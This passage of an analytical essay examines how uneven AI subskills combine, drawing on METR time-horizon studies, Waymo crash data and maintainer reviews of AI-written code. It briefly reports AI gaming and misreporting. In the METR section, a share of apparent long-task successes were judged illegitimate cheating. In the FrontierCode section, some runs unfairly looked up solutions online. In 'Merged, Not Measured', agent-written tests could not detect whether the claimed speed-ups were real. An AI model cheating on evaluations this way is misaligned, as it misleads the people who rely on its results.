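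The paper's BIC, a stricter measure of fit, also favours the non-offsetting formula. But the published values imply a sample size of nine, although the study had 11 models and 1,040 questions. With a sample size of ten or more, the BIC would favour the formula with one ability. The predictions are therefore better evidence, and they favour the non-offsetting formula by 1.4 percentage points.

Larger models did better at what Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, which covers single actions and their immediate effects. Written reasoning also helped. Structural enumeration, which means working out which states are reachable at all, barely changed with model size. If the non-offsetting formula is right, larger models of this kind would gain less and less on questions that need both abilities. Huang and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which they note might behave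 differently.

They also performed the weak subskill for a 27-billion-parameter model by giving it a complete and correct list of the reachable states. The model's accuracy on questions about whether a state can be reached rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. An incorrect list made the model much worse, and irrelevant text of the same length had no effect, so the correct list helped because of its content.

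The list made little difference on the other two kinds of question that rely mainly on this subskill. Accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.3% on questions about which facts every plan requires, and rose from 6.9% to 10.0% on questions about which actions can ever become possible. If enumeration were the only bottleneck, accuracy should have improved clearly on all three kinds. The models may also have trouble using such a list, or the questions may require something other than these two abilities.

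Asking the model to write a program that listed the states lowered its accuracy on the first kind of question to 35.4%. Most failures came from errors in the programs, and the model answered correctly whenever its program produced a correct list. A computer can therefore list the states for the model, but only if the model describes the problem correctly, which is another subskill.

### Workplace tasks

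*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with an adjustable setting for how much strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. For each ability that a question needs, the formula uses a margin, which is the model's level minus the question's demand. At one end of the setting's range, the formula averages the margins, and at the other it counts only the lowest. If a model has margins of 3 and −1, and a margin of zero means a 50% chance of success, averaging gives a 73% chance and counting only the lowest margin gives 27%. The paper uses a setting between the two, which gives 42%.

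Prunty and colleagues chose this setting because it worked well on simulated models. They invented 20 models with known abilities, generated answers with the formula and checked how accurately they could recover the abilities from the answers. The average correlation between true and recovered abilities was 0.79 with averaging and 0.84 with the chosen setting. But they used the same rule to generate and analyse each set of answers, so the simulation shows which setting makes abilities easiest to measure, not how abilities combine in real models. They acknowledge this and leave the question to future work.

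For the workplace tasks, they asked 410 employees which abilities their work needs, then combined each of six AI systems' abilities using a different rule, a weighted geometric mean, which was also an assumption. When they varied the rule from strict to very forgiving, the strongest system stayed first in 17 of 18 work activities. The choice of rule matters less here because the six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in overall level. It would matter much more when comparing an AI with a person who has a very different skill profile.

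Another problem is that the employees described what a task demands of a person, which may differ from what it demands of an AI. Prunty and colleagues point out that human programmers rely on planning and on memory for procedures, whereas an AI may write the same program largely by matching patterns. A list of the subskills that people need can therefore include weaknesses that don't limit an AI and miss others that do.

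### Two kinds of question

The best way to combine subskills may differ from question to question. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills each question needs, and the researchers grouped these into 100 skills. They then trained a small neural network to estimate each model's skills from its answers. The only constraint on how the network combines skills is that more of a skill never lowers the predicted chance of success.

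For example, in one question several people trade books, and the solver must track both the order of events and who has which book. Another question involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu.

| Skills the model has | Book trading | Word limit and Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only the first (order of events; word limits) | 33% | 97% |
| Only the second (who has what; Urdu) | 22% | 42% |
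| Neither | 10% | 12% |

The book question fits the non-offsetting formula very well. Under that formula, the two skills contribute separate chances of success, and the other three figures imply that models with both should score 0.33 × 0.22 / 0.10, or 73%. The offsetting formula implies 56%. The strict weakest-link rule fits less well than the non-offsetting formula because each skill helps somewhat without the other, as AlphaGo's two networks did.

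On the second question, the same multiplication gives an impossible 340%, so the non-offsetting formula can't be right there. Arda and colleagues describe either skill as sufficient. That is true of the word-limit skill but overstates the effect of the Urdu skill, which brings accuracy to only 42%. The question seems to depend mainly on the word-limit skill, and the Urdu skill may help only a little.

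Arda and colleagues chose these two questions as examples, so the pair doesn't show how common each kind is. The groups of models could also differ in other ways. Models with both book-trading skills are probably better in general, which may have raised their 74%. The lists of skills contain errors too. When three annotators checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question, a majority rejected 16%.

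For questions already in its data, a formula that gave each model a single ability score also predicted answers better than the 100 skills did, although it had the advantage of fitting each question's difficulty separately. The skills were more useful for choosing which model should answer a new question. Choosing by skill gave 65.7% right answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model. In these benchmarks, a model's particular skills therefore matter, but much less than its overall ability.

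### Predicting success from a task's demands

If a task's demands and a model's abilities determine success, researchers should be able to predict the model's results on tasks it has never tried. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to a top category of 5 and above. In their example, a model has four abilities rated 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has matching demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third is far higher than the question requires.

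This example follows the weakest-link rule, but the prediction method doesn't assume that rule. It uses a trained program that averages many decision trees and can learn almost any way of combining the demands. The program's success can show that the demands matter, but not how they combine.

Predictions were scored by the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across 15 models, predictions from the ratings averaged 0.84 for familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69. The ratings therefore helped most on the least familiar questions.

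Much of this predictive power comes from features that aren't abilities. A version of the program given only a question's length, how unusual it was and how easy its answer was to guess still scored 0.74 on familiar kinds of questions. Predictions were less reliable for some of the strongest models. For o1, the most capable model in the study, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar kinds of questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for the older GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

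The profiles also show that different methods improve different subskills. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to write out their reasoning were better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. Between the two largest models in a family, the larger one scored only slightly better on nearly every scale. If a subskill that the current method doesn't improve limits performance on a task, further progress may require a different method.

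### Models above expert level

These studies provide little evidence about how subskills combine once a system is better than the experts. Some of the systems had passed expert level on particular tests, as o1 had on GPQA. But none of the studies compared a system with human experts on both a whole task and its parts, or repeated that comparison as the system surpassed the experts.

The scales in Zhou and colleagues' study could in principle extend that far. A question is at level 5 if about 100,000 people would have to try it to make it almost certain that at least one would get it right. But few of their questions were that hard, and the best models still solved a good share of those. Prunty and colleagues used a similar scale and tested the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of their questions reached level 5 on any ability. Neither set of questions can therefore measure a system's greatest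 strengths.

DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed come closer to what is needed, because the complete program had already beaten a professional and the tests had no maximum score that could mask its strengths. A similar experiment with a language model would use a task on which the model already beats experts but can still improve, and would have an expert take over the model's weakest subskill.

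## Long tasks and the reliability of each step

Most experiments that break tasks into parts use only a few steps, but writing a program or running a research project can take hundreds. Suppose an AI gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it needs every step to be right but can't repair errors. It then completes n steps with probability p^n, which is the product rule of the O-ring model with equal skill at every step. The AI has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. In general, it finishes ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s, so once errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps it can finish with the same probability.

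Steady gains per step can therefore look like a sudden climb in the whole task. In the table, the error rate halves every year.

| Year | Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 17 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 98% | 34 | 67% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 69 | 82% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 | 90% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.75% | 277 | 95% | 61% |
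| 6 | 99.875% | 554 | 98% | 78% |

If a human expert gets 99.5% of steps right, the AI matches the expert in year 4. At that point, its success rate on the 200-step task is rising fastest, while its progress on the 20-step task seems to slow as it nears the expert. The AI's error rate per step halves every year on both tasks, so the difference comes from their length.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, and AI is often several times faster than people.

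METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

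The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

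The horizon's growth has also sped up. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the period since 2023, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest update. One possible reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found this effect at one company.

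The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes this wide range to a shortage of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its earlier set, and that most human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Cheating is another source of error. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR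 Benchmarking*.

The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain part of the apparent leap in the horizon.

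### Different kinds of work

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely, which is direct evidence of uneven subskills. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. AI also does worse on messier tasks, and its scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

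The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR has too few judgement tasks to say how fast this subskill is improving.

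Naam (2026) compares METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measurements gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long for comparable models.

Some of this gap may have causes other than weak subskills. METR's contractors start with little context, so a job that takes them an hour might take 15 minutes for an employee who knows the project. The AI's horizon would then be four times shorter when measured against the employee, even if its performance were the same. Some real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

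### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. This is the repeated-step formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An AI with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

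The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, AI would go from doing a task half the time to doing it 99% of the time in about three and a half years, or in less than two years if they double every 3.6 months.

Ord found that a constant-rate model fitted Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. But the measured 80% horizons are somewhat shorter than the constant-rate model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of 0.18.

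If the model holds, it also determines how uneven subskills combine. Suppose an AI has a half-life of ten hours on coding and 15 minutes on judgement, and a project is 95% coding and 5% judgement by time. The failure rates add up, so the half-life on the whole project is 1 / (0.95/10 + 0.05/0.25), or 3.4 hours. Flawless coding would raise it only to five hours, so the weak subskill does cap the half-life, but at 20 times the half-life on judgement alone. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so a constant failure rate implies an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds of work.

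### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord changed his mind in 2026, concluding from newer fits that an AI's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths can't support that conclusion, because the same pattern appears if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025.

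For example, suppose an AI has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes about 25% of ten-hour tasks. If a single constant failure rate applied to all tasks, it would complete about 6% of twenty-hour tasks, but it completes 12.5%. Its hourly failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer only because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

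Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times out of four at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task.

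That reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. An open model with 8 billion parameters got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. Most of the effect on the first model came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. METR's results therefore can't show whether AI gets worse during a long task or does worse on every part of it from the start.

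### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured the accuracy of individual steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer, although small ones were already nearly perfect on a single step.

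Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Very large models overcame most of the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue a text also continue its pattern of mistakes.

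Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Zhao's models also reasoned before answering but still did worse on longer tasks, so reasoning removes one cause of declining accuracy but not all of them.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading 2025 models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The table's last column gives the accuracy per step implied by the repeated-step formula.

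| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Models whose limits differ 18-fold thus differ by less than 0.2 percentage points in reliability per step. On a test of single steps, all four would score as nearly perfect. But adding numbers is a poor model of most long work, because one can split the list and add the parts separately. For that reason, METR wouldn't count it as a long task, just as it doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task.

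### Checking and repairing errors

The repeated-step formula assumes that every error is fatal, but programmers run their code, see it fail and fix it. If an AI makes errors on 1% of steps and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong, and the longest task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore extend the horizon as much as making a tenth as many errors in the first place. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of growing horizons.

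*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that checking can also introduce errors, because models asked to reconsider their answers can change correct ones to wrong ones. If the AI in the example also spoiled 1% of its correct steps, about 1.1% of steps would end up wrong. It would then have a 50% chance of finishing a 63-step task, which is shorter than the task it could finish half the time without checking.

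So checking is a subskill that affects all the others. It depends on feedback, which comes quickly in programming but slowly in much other work. This could partly explain why AI can complete long software tasks but does poorly on tasks that need judgement.

### People on long tasks

As tasks get longer, people's success rate falls more slowly than AI's. In Ord's reading of Kwa and colleagues' data, people completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. If their chance of failing had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at fixing their mistakes. But the data also combine people of different ability, which slows the decline just as combining tasks of different difficulty does.

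The difference in how people and AI handle longer tasks can lengthen the time AI takes to pass through the human range, even if AI progress doesn't slow. An AI with a constant failure rate would match these people on 1.5-hour tasks once its half-life reached 1.5 hours, but it would need a half-life of about 5.2 hours to match their 20% success rate on 12-hour tasks. Going from 1.5 to 5.2 hours would take about a year if the half-life doubled every seven months, or about six months if it doubled every 3.6 months.

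The horizon's growth shows no sign of slowing since AI passed the contractors' halfway mark. The horizon grew from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to a 40-hour week by November 2026, which is about four doublings in 15 months and faster than the long-run trend. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and METR had asked the contractors to work as quickly as possible.

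### One weak step or many unreliable ones

An AI's success rate on a long task doesn't show whether it has one bad step or many slightly unreliable ones. An AI that gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time and one step right half the time completes the whole task 45% of the time, and so does an AI that gets each of 100 steps right 99.2% of the time. Making the weak step as reliable as the others would raise the first AI's success rate to 90%. Perfecting any one step would barely help the second AI, but halving its error rate at every step would raise its success rate to 67%.

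METR's repeated runs show that AI's failures aren't spread evenly over tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six attempts would all end the same way on only 3% of them. An AI needs a success rate of about 89% per attempt to succeed six times in a row at least half the time, and a rate of 11% or lower to fail six times in a row that often. Its failure rate per minute must therefore be about 19 times as high on tasks it consistently fails as on tasks of the same length that it consistently completes.

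The results on METR's tasks fit a model in which some tasks make demands that the AI usually can't meet better than one in which every minute of work carries the same risk. They don't show that each failed task has a single weakest step, because an AI would also fail almost every time at a task with a hundred moderately unreliable steps. Sinha and colleagues' addition experiments show that small, scattered errors are enough to ruin a long task even when every step is easy.

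## Driving and software work in daily use

Outside games, self-driving is the clearest case of AI staying near human level for years. Robot cars showed promise in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2017, Alexander thought they had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best, with superb reactions but trouble with ice and animals. By 2026, driverless taxis in several American cities had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

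### Rare situations on the road

A driver has to cope with an enormous number of rare situations. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, lists many of them, including black ice, faded lane markings, fire hoses, and police directing traffic. Nobody foresaw some of the problems. People deliberately confused driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a car from the company Cruise entered a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

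Engineers also have to discover these problems in order, because a car must stay in its lane to get far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and must cope with rubbish to cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Fixing one problem exposes others, so the goal can seem further away even as the cars improve.

The damage a rare weakness does depends on how often it comes up, because crashes in different situations add up. A car that crashes a tenth as often as a person on 99% of its miles could crash 90 times as often on the other 1% and still match people overall. If engineers then raised it to human level in those situations, its total crash rate would fall to about a ninth of the human rate. So one severe weakness can keep a car's overall crash rate at the human level, and a sudden repair would improve it sharply. But the operator can get nearly the same result without a repair by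 keeping the car away from the difficult 1%.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has limited where its cars drive. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo notes that its cities have no significant snow, so its safety record contains almost no evidence about ice, the weakness Alexander mentioned first. Its crash figures also don't show how engineers dealt with the other rare situations. They may have improved the software, improved the maps or chosen routes carefully.

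### Crash rates

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places. Companies had to report even scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate.

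Waymo's own figures are more recent and agree closely on injuries. Waymo's September update (2026) covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that Waymo calculates for average drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

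The two comparisons differ most in Austin. The IIHS found a crash rate there 4% higher than human drivers', though from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS figures include less serious crashes and come from earlier years. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous.

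Waymo's advantage over people varies greatly by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. If Waymo eliminated every other type, its overall reduction in crashes would rise only from 82% to about 91%. That limit is far above human level, and it may reflect other drivers' mistakes rather than a weak subskill, because the figures count crashes regardless of fault and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

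These comparisons are with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, drowsy or distracted, not with a skilled professional. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow the same comparison with taxi drivers. If taxi drivers had half the average injury rate, a figure chosen only for illustration, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, and the figures cover only city driving in mild climates, which is just part of what professional drivers do.

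### Gradual gains after passing people

Waymo's crash rate has shown no visible sharp drop since it fell below the average driver's. An earlier Waymo release put it at 0.82 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, compared with 2.92 for human drivers, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The cumulative rate for the same two cities through June 2026 works out to about 0.61, a quarter lower than the earlier figure.

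Waymo's cumulative totals are slow to show recent changes, but the difference between the last two updates covers only the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Waymo added 50.7 million miles and about 25 injury crashes, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.71 for all its earlier driving. The human benchmark for the added miles was also lower, so Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers hardly changed.

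A jump could have come earlier, before Waymo had enough driverless miles to measure it. But a long list of rare problems is a reason to expect gradual progress. Suppose 100 kinds of rare event each cause 1% of a car's crashes, and engineers fix ten kinds a year. The crash rate then falls by the same amount every year, but the average distance between crashes grows by 11% in the first year and doubles in the ninth. A graph of distance would therefore show a late surge even though the work was steady.

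Weekly Waymo rides rose 25-fold, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Nothing in the crash figures suggests a comparable improvement in driving skill.

The cars' reputation also lagged behind their safety. In 2023, Second Thoughts still described self-driving cars as "not ready for prime time", yet over 2021 to 2024 Waymo's cars crashed much less than people did. These judgements can both be right, because a taxi that blocks a fire crew or gets stuck in concrete has failed at part of a driver's job without necessarily having a crash that the IIHS would count. The cars had passed human level by crash rate, but they still couldn't finish every journey a taxi driver would accept.

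### Code that passes its tests

Software work has a similar gap between a narrow measure and the whole job. Programmers submit changes to a project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers merge the ones they accept. Automated tests check whether code gives the right results. Maintainers also want code that others can understand, that comes with its own tests and that doesn't break anything else.

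METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that a maintainer could have merged without further work.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other problems of quality and one had a fault in its core function. Every solution that METR read had at least three kinds of fault, so better testing alone would not have made any of them acceptable. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task took, so the AI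 had done much of the work even though its solutions did not meet the maintainers' standard.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To measure the reviewers' strictness, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had once accepted, and they approved only 68% of these.

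METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. Even with this upward adjustment, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The faults changed as the models improved. Claude Opus 4 failed the automated tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the new passes had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. As the weakest-link rule predicts, progress on one subskill brought little until another caught up. But the evidence covers three models and 95 tasks, and the rule fits partly because maintainers either accept or reject each piece of work as a whole.

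Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considers this weak evidence, since the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the leading models of their time. The comparison with people was also unequal, because the AI had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

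According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the stricter standard cuts the 50% time horizon in this study from 50 minutes to 8. One reader objected that the study had stopped just before a noticeable improvement in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Another reader merges everything on a one-person project and fixes the problems later, which makes the code worse but the work faster. A subskill that decides the outcome of a large project can matter much less in a small one.

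### Newer models and merged code

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer models on a similar question. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and defined what they would merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on those 50.

One task asked for a single function to print every warning in a program. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. The maintainer had classed this as a "blocker", a fault serious enough to reject the submitted code.

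A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and a weighted sum of criteria determines the score of the rest. Version 1.1 keeps this rule and also gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Because the scoring itself applies the weakest-link rule, low scores aren't independent evidence for that rule. They do suggest that quality remained an obstacle in mid-2026, provided the blockers match what maintainers reject in practice. Cognition, which made the benchmark, sells a coding agent. Its announcement gives no score for human programmers, though METR's 68% indicates that they would not get full marks.

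*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original change also made about 70% of those fixes. Almost nothing visible at the time of merging predicted which changes would need a fix.

A maintainer can also accept code that doesn't do what its description promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Eighteen met the paper's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not have detected the improvement. Measuring a change is also a subskill, and in these cases both the agents and their reviewers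 often neglected it.

### Mollick's bottlenecks

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI at work, describes the same unevenness in *The Shape of AI*, on the blog One Useful Thing. He and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 for AI's mix of very strong and very weak abilities. Mollick uses "bottleneck" to mean a weakness that stops AI from taking over a task, and writes, "A system is only as functional as its worst components."

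His main example is a study of Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. With careful prompting and support, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve reviews in two days, which would traditionally take about twelve work-years. It screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person had to handle such cases.

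The example supports a weaker rule than the one Mollick states. A small bottleneck can keep a person in the job while the person and AI together far exceed what people could do alone. The missing step prevented full automation, but it didn't hold the whole job at human speed. Suppose that step had made up 1% of the original work and only a person could do it. The reviews would then take about six weeks of human labour instead of twelve years.

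Mollick expects AI companies to concentrate on whichever abilities lag. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Solving such a problem can sharply improve the whole system. In Mollick's example, language models could already summarise a book well but had to build slides by writing code, which gave dull results. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. The improvement came from avoiding the old weakness as much as from fixing it, and the evidence for it is Mollick's own experience with the tools.

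Companies can concentrate on a weakness only if they can measure progress on it. METR suggested in 2025 that AI graders might provide a training signal for qualities that tests can't check, such as clear documentation. FrontierCode already uses a language model to judge code quality. If such graders are reliable, companies will probably work on gaps like the one between code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept, and those gaps should shrink. If the graders aren't reliable, models may learn to write code that scores well but that maintainers still reject.

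Tomas Pueyo, whose drawing Mollick discusses, thinks jaggedness will stop mattering because AI's abilities keep growing while human abilities hardly do, so even AI's worst ability would eventually pass the human level. That requires the worst ability to grow too, and Mollick points to permanent memory as one that had barely improved. Mollick expects "many lurches", but he told Sana Labs that AI usually gets steadily better across the board and that large leaps in one area, such as the one reasoning models brought, are the exception.

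### Delays that have nothing to do with ability

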